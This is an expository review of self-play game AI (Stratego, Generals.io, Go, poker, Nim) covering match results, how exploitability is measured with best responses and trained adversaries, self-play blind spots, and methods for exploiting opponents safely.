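Ataraxos played 20 games against Niemeijer over three weeks, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. If the players were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 series. The games were not independent, however, because Niemeijer could change his approach from one to the next. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and paid him a $1,000 fee plus $100 for every win and $50 for every draw. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program.

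At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. A version for Barrage Stratego, which gives each player 8 pieces instead of the usual 40, played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It won every series, with 122 wins, 64 losses and 14 draws overall. The margin was narrower than in the full game, and the researchers note that individual results in Barrage depend more on luck.

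The final training runs for Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at the same prices, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long it took. Some of the difference comes from newer hardware and faster software. But Ataraxos needed far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion, so its learning method must have been more efficient too.

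### Generals.io

Straka and colleagues trained their 2026 program for Generals.io for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against the current version of itself, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They then ran it on the public two-player ladder for two months without updating it.

It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won about 70% of its games against the strongest group of human opponents. It beat the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 against Mithraaaa and 32–18 against shimatetsu. The record against Mithraaaa is hard to explain by luck, but a player facing an equal opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

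The researchers checked the program's ranking by recalculating everyone's ratings in six ways from the 173,776 ranked games of those two months. The program came first each time, but the version that gave the most weight to recent games left a 25% chance that another player was at least as strong.

An earlier program by two of the same researchers, zero v3, started by imitating expert games, then used extra rewards for intermediate progress and a population of training partners. It only reached the top 25. The new program beat it 22–1, losing once because of a connection failure. Intermediate rewards did help in a separate experiment, where programs that received them were 150 Elo points stronger than programs without them after a day of training, and 90 points stronger after two. The researchers suspect that the advantage would keep shrinking with more training, but they did not run the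 comparison long enough to find out.

The new program had some help from its designers. A player wins by capturing the enemy general, and two players moving at random hardly ever manage this on a full-sized map. The designers therefore placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart at first, then moved them further apart in stages as the program improved.

The table compares the help each program had in training.

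| Program | Human games | Past versions as opponents | Hand-designed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Only the best version so far, playing both sides | No |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No |
| DeepStack | No | No | No |
| Libratus | Only opponents' bet sizes, during the match | No | No |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Five | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepNash | No | No | No |
| Ataraxos | No | No | No |
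| Generals.io program | No | No | No |

### Practical reasons for using self-play

Self-play is useful when human games are scarce or poor, or when a game is too new to have experts. Silver and colleagues note that expert data can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that a program trained to copy experts may never become much better than they are. Poker records also often leave out the cards of players who folded.

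Self-play also provides an opponent of about the right strength. If a beginner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating an expert, 1,000 games will contain about one win to learn from. Against a copy of itself, the beginner wins about half of the decisive games, and this stays true as it improves. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as learning from the strongest player in the world, itself. But equal strength does not always produce a useful result, as the random players of Generals.io showed.

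Self-play is also attractive because the rules determine who won, so a computer can score millions of games without asking a person which moves were good. Researchers can test a new version by having it play the old one, as AlphaGo Zero's designers did with 400 games every time they considered replacing the best network. For two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibrium also provides a precise definition of success, but in large games nobody can calculate the distance to it exactly. Designers therefore often rely on wins against earlier versions, which can mislead them if the versions beat one another in a cycle.

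Self-play became a natural first choice for new games as it produced more wins in board games and fast video games, with and without hidden information. This record probably makes the method look more reliable than it is, since a program that beats a champion is more likely to lead to a famous paper than one that never learns to play well. The wins also depended on better networks, more computing power and, in many cases, search during play.

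Computing power has become less of an obstacle. AlphaZero's designers used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate training games, while the Generals.io team used four graphics processors for the whole training run. These are different games, so the Stratego comparison is a better guide to how much the methods have improved. The researchers in both recent projects wrote simulators that run many games at once on graphics processors. The one for Generals.io can process more than 40 million turns per second on a single processor. Self-play is much less practical for a task that nobody can simulate quickly and accurately.

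### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

Winning a match does not show that a program has low exploitability, because the opponent best able to beat it may not have played.

Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one unusual kind of position, from which it always loses. If ordinary opponents reach such a position once in 10,000 games, the program has a 90% chance of playing 1,000 games without meeting one. But an opponent who knows how to force the position can win every time. The program then has an exploitability of 1, as bad as "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors, despite a nearly perfect match record.

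Playing more games against the same opponent gives a more precise estimate of the win rate against that opponent, but not against opponents with different styles. After AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory, we can be fairly confident that its opponent had less than a 3% chance of winning each game, because an opponent with a 3% chance would lose all 100 only about 5% of the time. But AlphaGo Zero's two main opponents were earlier versions of AlphaGo with similar designs, so they were not especially likely to find its weaknesses.

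A program can get better at beating itself while getting worse against others. Ataraxos's search uses its own network to play both sides, and a penalty normally keeps the result close to that network's original choices. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved without search. They explain that the search exploited quirks in its own network that other opponents did not share.

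The matches against Niemeijer and Mithraaaa are more informative than one-off games because both people could learn over many games how a fixed program played. But Niemeijer had only 20 games and Mithraaaa only 256, and Niemeijer could not inspect Ataraxos's network or practice against a private copy. A program trained to beat a fixed opponent can play millions of games against it, which gives it a much better chance of finding a rare weakness.

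## How close do trained agents come to an equilibrium, and where do they fall short?

To measure a program's exploitability, researchers find a best response, the opponent strategy that does best against it. With the program's strategy fixed, this is a single-player problem that they can solve exactly by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the opponent's information states, they weigh the hidden cards or pieces the program might have, given its play so far, and choose the action that earns the most. The best response's winnings in the two seats give the exploitability, even if nobody knows the value of the game.

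The calculation has to cover the whole game. For Leduc poker it takes about 30 microseconds, according to *Approximate exploitability*. Rudolph and colleagues compared learning algorithms on five much larger games, the largest with 29 billion states. OpenSpiel, a standard software library for game research, ran out of memory on all five. They wrote their own software, which represents the games about a thousand times more compactly and needs less than two minutes on ordinary hardware. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10¹⁴ decision points and is close to the largest game for which the calculation is practical, while the no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰.

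### Cepheus and the no-limit poker programs

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for the full game of two-player limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, used more than 900 years of processor time to compute the strategy, which fills 11 terabytes. Its measured exploitability was so close to zero that Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe the game as essentially solved.

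In no-limit hold'em, researchers had only been able to compare programs by having them play one another. Lisý and Bowling introduced a cheaper test called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against a program, and can look up what the program would do with any cards. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
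3. For each bet it could make, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would beat the hands that stay in, assuming that nobody bets again.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if no action has a positive expectation.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. Suppose also that a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and that local best response would win 25% of the time against the hands that don't fold. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so local best response bets.

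Local best response is a legal strategy, so on average it cannot win more than the best possible opponent. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The bound can be loose because the method looks only one action ahead. For example, the best response to someone who always calls is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on any hand more likely to win than lose. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it earned 49.

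Results here are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). A player who always folds loses 750 mBB/h, the average of the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large. The four competition programs tested against local best response did much worse than that.

| Program | Loss when local best response could only fold or call (mBB/h) | Largest loss in any test (mBB/h) | Largest loss compared with always folding |
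|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 | 6.7 times |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 | 6.4 times |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 5.4 times |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 | 4.4 times |

Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where fewer than 24 mBB/h decided each match among the top three. The match results did not show that either program could lose thousands of mBB/h. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although Slumbot's losses were larger.

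The programs had used counterfactual regret minimization to solve a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Most of the losses remained when local best response used only those bet sizes, so grouping the hands was the main problem.

A fifth program distinguished every hand, but its strategy covered only two bets, the size of the pot and all the player's chips. When local best response was limited to those bets, it lost 536 mBB/h, although an exact best response with the same options would have won 90. When local best response could choose from 56 bets, it won 2,403. A program that beats local best response may therefore still be highly exploitable.

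### Trained adversaries

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about how poker hands end. In other games, researchers can use an adversary, an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent. The adversary in *Approximate exploitability* uses a search guided by a neural network, much like AlphaZero, but learns by playing against the fixed opponent instead of against itself. In games with hidden information, the adversary uses the opponent's strategy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is.

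In small games, the researchers could check the adversary against exact calculations. Against random players and simple trained agents in Leduc poker and liar's dice, it found between 86% and 99.6% of the true exploitability. In no-limit hold'em with a few permitted bet sizes, it found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acted at random, while local best response found 65%. Against a player who always called, the adversary found only 69%, while local best response found 99% because its rule of thumb describes that player exactly. Since both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, a researcher can run both and keep the higher figure.

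An adversary's training can also fail. The researchers trained their own version of AlphaZero for chess and attacked copies saved at different stages. The adversary learned to beat a copy from 50,000 training updates, but not copies from 100,000 updates or more. The researchers think it never won a game against the later copies, so it had no wins to learn from. In Go, the adversary learned to beat their program however many simulations the program used, although learning took longer when the program searched more.

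Programs with the same exploitability can also differ in how much training an adversary needs to beat them. An adversary would immediately beat a chess program that always resigns, but might need millions of games to learn to beat one that loses only to an obscure sequence of moves.

Like PSRO, the methods in *ApproxED* (2023) use learned best responses during training. They adjust the players' strategies to reduce an estimate of exploitability, and they outperformed earlier methods in games with a continuous range of actions. The estimate may still miss weaknesses that the learned responses do not exploit.

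### Networks and tables

Rudolph and colleagues report exploitabilities for both tables and neural networks in phantom tic-tac-toe and the abrupt version of dark Hex. The best table-based algorithms had exploitabilities of about 0.0004 and 0.0006, respectively, after 512 iterations. A network trained with magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps had approximate exploitabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20. The network's values are hundreds of times higher, and its true exploitabilities are probably higher still, since approximate best responses can miss weaknesses.

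The table-based algorithms had a large advantage because they covered the entire game on every iteration. The network trained for 10 million steps on games with 6 million and 27 million information states, and many of those steps went over openings it had already seen.

### How self-play can leave an error uncorrected

Self-play produces training data only from positions that the current players reach. Elsewhere, the program depends on its network to generalize correctly.

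In one example game, player 1 moves left or right. Moving left ends the game in a draw. If player 1 moves right, player 2 chooses between a good reply and a bad one.

| Moves | Player 1's result |
|---|---|
| Left | 0 |
| Right, then the good reply | −1 |
| Right, then the bad reply | +1 |

At the start of training, the program tries every move. It learns the good reply as player 2 and learns as player 1 that moving right loses, so it then always moves left. The position after a move to the right is now off-path, meaning that two players following the equilibrium would never reach it.

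Training the network on other positions can then change player 2's reply to a move right. Self-play will not reveal the change, because the program still evaluates moving right as a loss for player 1 and so every game against itself remains a draw. An opponent who moves right as player 1 wins every time. If the two sides alternate seats, that opponent wins half a point per game on average, so the exploitability is 0.5. An exact equilibrium strategy cannot contain this error, because player 1 would gain by moving right if player 2 chose the bad reply more than half the time.

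A little random exploration would fix the problem in this game. The program would occasionally move right, win, and start moving right more often. As player 2, it would then relearn the good reply. Exploration is much less effective when an error lies deeper in the game. If reaching the error takes five unusual moves in a row, each with a 1% chance, self-play gets there on average once in 10 billion games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, so it would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that position.

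*Approximate exploitability* suggests that something similar may explain its Go result. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed, predicting a win with high confidence, and lost when the computer counted the score. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, but most computer versions of Go do not remove them. The paper's best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had forgotten that they were losing. More search sometimes lowered its estimate of the value of passing, but not soon enough to change the move. This weakness is rather artificial because it depends on the scoring rule.

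### Nim

A program can also misjudge positions when nobody is trying to trick it. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim, an impartial game, meaning that the available moves do not depend on whose turn it is. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Perfect play depends on the heap sizes written in binary, one above another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, so only the middle column is odd. Reducing the 3 to a 1, or 001, makes every column even.

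Neural networks have trouble learning whether a count is odd or even, because removing a single counter can reverse the answer. Zhou and Riis point out that covering a small part of a Nim position can leave no information about who is winning, whereas the visible part of a chess or Go board usually still gives some.

They tested how often the value network, the part of the program that predicts the result, correctly identified the winning side.

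| Heaps | Starting sizes | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | About 50% |

Even the five-heap figure is less impressive than it looks, because someone who called every position a win would also be right 90% of the time. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move, since for any sizes of the four smaller heaps, exactly one size of the largest heap makes the position losing. The program had learned something about the five-heap game, because it chose correct moves much more often than a random player. With seven heaps, its preferred moves were hardly better than random.

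The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, even though its value network remained no better than chance.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any legal position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. Taking both counters from the larger heap wins, because the players must then take the other 100 one at a time, starting with the opponent. A champion only needs to know that move. With 99 heaps of one, the winning move is to take just one counter from the larger heap, so an expert has to tell whether the number of single-counter heaps is odd or even.

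Missing data only partly explains the Nim results. Zhou and Riis attribute them mainly to the difficulty of learning whether counts are odd or even, made worse by misleading game results. Early in training, both sides blunder so often that the eventual winner may have been losing for most of the game. Training on more games from rare positions might therefore not be enough. Their program was also much smaller than AlphaZero and used only 50 to 100 simulations per move instead of 800, although they report that adjusting its settings helped little.

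Much larger programs have blind spots too. Zhou and Riis describe a chess game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela could have forced checkmate in five moves, but its network rated another move higher. It had not found the checkmate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess search would normally find it almost at once.

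### Starting games from varied positions

If self-play seldom reaches a position, designers can start some training games there. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) takes starting positions from recorded games. The recorded players need to reach a wide range of situations but don't need to play well in them, because the program learns its own moves from there.

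To test the method, Lanier and colleagues made two small games much harder to explore: Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with four cards per suit. Before taking an action, a player had to walk across a grid to the square for that action. The time limit allowed exactly the 10 or 20 steps required, and a player who failed to arrive forfeited the game, with a larger penalty than for any ordinary loss. A player who moved at random would reach a given square 20 steps away at most once in about 500 million attempts, while training lasted only 16 million steps. Because the players could not see or obstruct each other on the grid, the researchers could translate each trained strategy back into the original game and calculate its exploitability exactly.

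They recorded 1,000 games played by a simple program that always walked correctly but chose its actions at random. They then trained agents with two regularized versions of PPO, starting none, half or all of the training games from recorded positions.

Without the grid, all the agents reached similarly low exploitability. In Goofspiel with 10-step walks, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, and with 20-step walks it stayed near 6, having learned essentially nothing. Agents that used recorded positions kept improving in both games. In Goofspiel, starting every training game from a recorded position worked better than starting half of them that way, probably because most games from the normal start ended in uninformative forfeits.

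Changing the starting positions can cause a new problem in games with hidden information, because the right reply depends on how the opponent would have played up to that point. Lanier and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which player 1 secretly chooses A or B, and player 2 then does the same. The table gives player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | −1 | +1 |
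| **Player 1: B** | +1 | −10 |

In equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 11/13. The recorded players chose A and B equally often, so when training starts just after player 1's move, player 1 has already chosen B in half of the games. Against that mixture, player 1 averages 0 if player 2 chooses A and −4.5 if player 2 chooses B, so player 2 learns to prefer B. In the real game, player 1 can exploit this by always choosing A. When every training game started from a recorded position, exploitability settled above 0.7.

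The remedy was to start half the games normally and tell the players which kind of start each game had. The players could then learn a separate strategy for normal games while sharing skills, such as how to cross the grid, across both kinds of game. Lanier and colleagues proved that if the players reach an equilibrium of this combined game, their strategies for normal starts form an equilibrium of the original game. In experiments, players trained this way avoided most of the bias and still learned to cross the grid.

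So far the evidence comes from small games and artificial recordings. The recorded players acted at random and so reached every part of these games, whereas skilled people tend to avoid strange positions. Human recordings could therefore help a program learn long sequences of actions without showing it the positions a hostile opponent would seek out.

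## What does an equilibrium strategy fail to win from opponents who make mistakes?

A program that played an exact equilibrium would have no weakness for a trained adversary to find, but it could still win much less than possible from someone who plays badly. Against the earlier opponent who throws rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, the equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average. Always throwing paper earns 0.25 points per game, but it loses 1 point per game if the opponent switches to always throwing scissors.

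One compromise is to throw paper with probability q and follow the equal mixture the rest of the time. This earns 0.25q per game against the biased opponent and loses q per game to one who always throws scissors. With q = 0.2, the player earns 0.05 points per game against the first opponent or loses 0.2 to the second. The possible loss is four times the possible gain for any q. If those are the only two opponents the player might face, this compromise beats the equal mixture only when the player is more than 80% sure of facing the biased one.

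### Which mistakes cost the opponent something

Suppose the game has a fourth gesture, feather, which draws against itself and loses to everything else. The equilibrium is still to throw rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. An equilibrium player wins whenever the opponent throws feather, so an opponent who throws it in 10% of games loses 0.1 points per game on average. How the opponent divides the other 90% among rock, paper and scissors makes no difference.

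In any two-player zero-sum game, every action that the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses earns the opponent exactly the value of the game against an equilibrium player. An opponent who chooses those actions in the wrong proportions therefore loses nothing. The equilibrium player gains only when the opponent takes an action that earns less than the value.

In Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, an equilibrium strategy can profit from one mistake and gain nothing from another. In one equilibrium, player 1 always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. Against this strategy, player 2 does equally well by calling or folding with the queen, so always calling with it costs nothing. But folding the king to a bet turns a certain win of 2 chips into a loss of 1. Player 1 bluffs into a king in one hand out of 18, so this mistake costs player 2 an average of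 a sixth of a chip per hand.

Player 1 has to stop bluffing to profit from the opponent who always calls with the queen. If player 2 makes no other mistakes, this raises player 1's average from −1/18 of a chip per hand, the value of the game to player 1, to +1/18. If player 2 responds by always folding the queen, player 1's average falls to −1/9. Relative to the value of the game, player 1 therefore stands to gain 1/9 of a chip per hand or lose 1/18, much better odds than in rock-paper-scissors.

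### Play after a blunder

An equilibrium strategy can also fail to punish a serious blunder. In the following game, the opponent moves first and can end the game in a draw. If the opponent blunders instead, the player chooses between a win and a draw.

| Moves | Player's result |
|---|---|
| Opponent ends the game | 0 |
| Opponent blunders, player takes the win | +1 |
| Opponent blunders, player takes the draw | 0 |

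Suppose the opponent's strategy is to end the game and the player's is to take the draw after a blunder. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The player cannot gain by planning to take the win, because the opponent never blunders, and the opponent cannot gain by blundering, because the result would still be a draw. The player's strategy guarantees the value of the game, so its exploitability is zero. A trained adversary could never reveal that the player passes up a win after a blunder, because it is trained to beat the player, and no strategy can.

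Game theorists have refined the Nash equilibrium to exclude such strategies. In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium from the start of the game and from every later point that could be the start of its own game. The position after the blunder is such a point, and taking the win is the only equilibrium there, so subgame perfection requires it. In a finite game of perfect information, working backwards from the final positions produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

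Subgame perfection is little help in poker, because a subgame has to start at a point where the player to move knows exactly what has happened, and poker players do not know each other's cards. Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, deals with hidden information by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, so each player must choose every available action with at least some tiny probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is one that equilibria of this altered game approach as those probabilities shrink to zero.

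If the opponent in the example blunders with probability 0.001, taking the win earns 0.001 points per game on average, while taking the draw earns nothing. Taking the win is better at any blunder probability above zero. Random exploration during self-play has a similar effect.

The definition of trembling-hand perfection does not specify which mistakes are more likely. An equilibrium meets it if its strategies are best replies to at least one pattern of tiny mistakes, which need not be the pattern of any real opponent. Suppose a poker player makes a bet of a size that no equilibrium strategy uses. The right reply may be to call if people tend to make that bet with weak hands, and to fold if they tend to make it with strong hands. Neither of Selten's refinements helps against the biased opponent in rock-paper-scissors, because playing each move a third of the time is the only equilibrium strategy.

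### Lost positions

In a game without draws, a lost position is one where every available move loses against perfect play. All the moves therefore have the same value, and an equilibrium strategy, even a subgame-perfect one, may choose any of them. It need not prefer a move that the opponent is more likely to answer with a mistake.

Suppose a player in a lost position has two moves. After the first, 19 of the opponent's 20 possible replies keep the win, and after the second, only 1 does. Most people would choose the second. Trembling-hand perfection would also select it if all mistakes were equally likely. But the single winning reply might be an obvious recapture that any beginner would find, so to set good traps, a player has to know which replies people find difficult.

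In a won position, an equilibrium strategy may also give away most of a large lead, as long as the remaining lead is enough to win.

A program can distinguish between lost positions if it counts points. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that learned by self-play, does this in part. Counting points gives a program a reason to keep the margin small, but not necessarily to gamble. Suppose a quiet move loses by 5 points for certain, while a risky one loses by 20 points against the correct reply and wins by 1 point against any other. A program that assumes perfect replies and maximizes its score plays the quiet move and loses every time.

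### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He played black and started each game with two stones on the board. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* put this advantage at about 18.5 points and his estimated chance of winning at 99%. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

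After the match, Shin told reporters that "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect" and that it did not take desperate risks even when behind, according to The Korea Times. In a later interview, Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he explained that he had planned to play defensively and exploit KataGo's policy of playing only its highest-rated moves. He found it hard to call this plan a success in the second game but thought it had worked in the third.

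He describes something like an equilibrium player in a lost position, which has no reason to prefer moves that a human would find difficult. But KataGo's training did prepare it for handicap games. In *KataGo new run*, its developer, lightvector (2020), described adding some self-play games in which one side searched more than the other but started at a disadvantage. An extra input indicated which side the network was playing. The side with more search learned to make the position messy, and the side with less learned to play solidly. When giving large handicaps, this version of KataGo no longer began by invading all four corners, perhaps because those invasions settled the position too quickly.

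In a real handicap game, KataGo can use the same input to treat White as the stronger player. The example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, turns this on by default, at 0.045 doublings of search per point of the opponent's lead. If this works as the setting's name suggests, KataGo would treat an 18-point handicap as an advantage of at most 0.8 doublings, or about 1.75 times as much search. Users can manually set an advantage of up to eight times as much search. It is not clear whether the organizers of Shin's match kept the default.

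Such assumptions about the opponent can greatly change results. Vargo, in *KataGo : How many stones ?*, tested the reverse case, in which a version of KataGo with very little search received three stones from one with much more. The low-search version won only 11 of 35 games, but won 28 of 35 after an update made it play more cautiously when receiving stones. The developer still called KataGo's handling of handicap games "pretty basic". The release notes in KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* suggest that users could probably do better by tuning the adjustment to a specific opponent and time limit.

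KataGo did not always play quietly in the match. Its second move in the first game was so unusual that Shin said it made a month of preparation useless, although he thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. A person might play such a move to unsettle an opponent, but KataGo had no information about what Shin had prepared. In the second game, its aggressive play made Shin briefly think he might lose, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

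The second game also gives better evidence of what KataGo lacked. The players followed a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board. This left less room for complications, which helped the player who was ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily pointed out that KataGo did not account for how well Shin knew such sequences. He played more than 50 moves without an error. A program with a model of Shin might have chosen a less familiar sequence.

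KataGo was trained to make games difficult for a copy of itself that searches less, and such a copy makes different mistakes from a person. According to 류 (2026), in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다*, Shin put his chances of winning below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if it was decided late, in a close endgame. KataGo was not trained to look for this difference between his chances in a fight and in an endgame.

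Shin warned that he still could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Three games are too few to tell, since a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three about 22% of the time.

### Restricted Nash response

A designer who has a model of the opponent but does not fully trust it can do better than the compromise with paper and equal thirds. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a method called restricted Nash response, which alters the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can do anything the rest of the time. The player then uses an equilibrium strategy of the altered game, which is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

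Here are the results for rock-paper-scissors when the model is the opponent who throws rock half the time.

| Value of p | Player's rock, paper and scissors | Average against the model | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

When p is below 2/3, the opponent can use the free games to throw enough paper and scissors to balance the extra rock, so equal thirds remains the best choice. When p is higher, the player stops throwing scissors but keeps some rock, until p rises further, as protection against an opponent who throws scissors. This mix of rock and paper earns 0.17 and can lose 0.33. Mixing extra paper into equal thirds at the same risk would earn only 0.08.

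Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. In the altered game, the player faces the model with probability p and the worst-case opponent otherwise, so a strategy that did better against the model and no worse against the worst-case opponent would do better in that game. The original strategy would then not have been a best response there.

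They tested the method on two-player limit hold'em. To model an opponent, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against a simple player that called and raised equally often, and counted the opponent's actions in each type of situation. They then calculated a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven programs. They chose p so that each restricted response's exploitability in their simplified version of the game was about 0.1 small bets per hand.

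The table gives winnings in the same unit. "Worst" is each strategy's lowest result against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response | Worst | Restricted Nash response | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
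| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 |

The near-equilibrium program beat all seven opponents, so it profited from some of their mistakes. But it won only 93 from A60, a failed experimental program that lost 2,170 to its best response. The best responses were fragile, since those to the other programs all lost to A60, even though A60 was among the weakest programs. The restricted response to A60 won more than six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and never lost more than 45 to any opponent.

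A player seldom knows in advance which model fits the opponent, so Johanson and colleagues built an adaptive program that chose among four counter-strategies according to how well each had done so far. They played it in 1,000-hand matches against two programs that none of the counter-strategies had been designed for. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did when its counter-strategies were restricted Nash responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses.

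In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling later adjusted the method to account for how much data the player has at each decision. In their version, the probability that the opponent must follow the model is higher at decisions where the player has seen the opponent act more often. The player can then exploit well-documented habits without relying on guesses about rare situations.

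### Two ways to score a poker competition

A competition's scoring rule also affects whether exploiting weak players is worth the risk. The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two rules. Under total bankroll, the program with the highest average winnings against the whole field came first. Under instant run-off, the organizers repeatedly removed the program with the lowest average and recalculated the results without it, until one program was left.

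Suppose only three of the strategies above had entered: the near-equilibrium program, the restricted response to A60, and A60 itself.

| Program | Against near-equilibrium | Against restricted response | Against A60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | – | +45 | +93 | +138 |
| Restricted response | −45 | – | +582 | +537 |
| A60 | −93 | −582 | – | −675 |

The restricted response wins easily on total bankroll, which rewards a program for taking as much as possible from weak players. Under instant run-off, those winnings no longer count once the weak players are eliminated. A60 drops out first, and the near-equilibrium program then wins by 45.

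### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can earn less than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, showed that in some games a player who meets the same opponent repeatedly can exploit mistakes and still guarantee at least the value on average over the whole match. This is possible in games where the opponent can make "gifts", mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy.

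In the four-gesture game, suppose the player begins by throwing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the opponent throws feather. The player wins a point whichever of the three comes up. The player can then risk that point by always throwing paper in the next game, in the hope that the opponent favours rock. Even if the opponent throws scissors, the player averages at least 0 over the two games.

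A gift is what the opponent's action gives away on average, so a lucky win does not count as one. If the opponent throws rock and the player's random choice happens to be paper, the player wins a point, but the average result against rock is still 0. If the player threw paper in the next game after every such win, an opponent could answer with scissors and win that game. The lucky win comes a third of the time, so the player's average total over the two games would be −1/3. Gifts are harder to measure in poker, because a player who never sees the opponent's folded cards has to assume the opponent held the hand that makes the gift smallest.

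There are no gifts in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so a safe player cannot profit from the opponent who throws rock half the time. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods in Kuhn poker, which does have gifts. Their more aggressive safe methods earned significantly more than choosing the most profitable equilibrium strategy for each hand. All their safe methods also outperformed an unrestricted best response against strong opponents that changed their play.

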